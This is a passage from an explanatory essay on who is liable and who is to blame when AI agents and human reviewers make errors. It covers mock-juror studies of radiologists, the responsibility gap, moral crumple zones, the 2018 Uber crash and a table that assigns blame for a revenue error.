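In a negligence trial, the records may show that the contracts agent found the right figure and a person approved the wrong one. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this evidence would count heavily against the partner.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% held the radiologist liable when there was no AI, 72.9% when an AI system had found the bleed, and 50.0% when the system had also missed it. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the system raised false alarms.

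How the professional uses the system also seems to matter. In a later experiment by the same group, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's finding already available. The share was 53% when the radiologist had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the finding. This gives the partner a legal reason to make notes before reading the agents' draft.

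Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described treatment decisions to about 2,000 US adults. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care, but those who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead got no comparable protection.

These were short written cases, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial. If real juries behave similarly, professionals will have a reason to go along with AI even when they doubt it, which could worsen automation bias. A firm can reduce that pressure by recording how often its agents raise false alarms and why the partner rejected a warning. To be a reasonable defence, the record would need to give a true reason, such as "The $20 million total omits two invoices", rather than just a click on "approve".

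### The responsibility gap

The law can decide who pays without settling who deserves blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that studies differ on whether the blame lies with the technology chief, the vendor or the board.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for some errors. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns can act on rules that neither its maker nor its user wrote or could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

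The revenue error partly fits this description. Nobody told the document reader to drop a footnote or could have predicted that it would drop that particular one.

A common reply is that someone always chose to deploy the system. On this view, the partner is responsible if they knew that agents sometimes drop caveats and that the price depended on one number, even if they didn't foresee the problem with the particular footnote. Similarly, a person who sends out an untested lorry driver is responsible for the risk without knowing which corner the driver will take too fast.

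This reply works well when the risk was known and a precaution was cheap, but less well when a firm tested its agents, paid for a proper review and was still unlucky. The firm should then bear the cost because it chose to use the system, but that choice doesn't show that anyone behaved badly. As with many ordinary accidents, there may be some harm that nobody is to blame for, and insurance can still compensate the victim.

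### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which the blame lands on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

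One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. But automation had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when flying had become difficult.

One party can be blamed for an error while another pays for the harm, as happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, who hadn't been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Uber paid the civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that rarely needed help.

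A reviewer who has 16 hours for 42 hours of checking could end up in a similar position. A fairer rule is that blame should follow the power to prevent the error:

| Who | What they could have done | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Made the document reader keep footnotes, or warned customers | It knew of the fault and told nobody |
| System owner | Let the accounts agent report an unreadable scan | Tests had already exposed false "agrees" entries |
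| Reviewer | Recomputed revenue from the audited accounts | The reviewer had the time and the documents but used the agents' spreadsheet |
| Partner | Refused to approve the figure | The partner saw both figures and didn't ask why they differed |
| Firm's managers | Paid for enough review | They knew that 16 hours wouldn't cover the work |

Several rows may apply at once, so this rule won't always identify a single culprit. Its answer can also depend on whether the aim is to prevent one error or many. The reviewer could have caught this error in about two hours. The provider's repair might take months, but it would protect every customer.

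The rule has to count the ability to find something out as a form of power. Otherwise, managers could escape blame by never asking how long a review takes, and a provider could escape it by never testing its product on bad scans. A manager who could have learned with one question that the reviewer had 16 hours is nearly as much to blame as one who knew.
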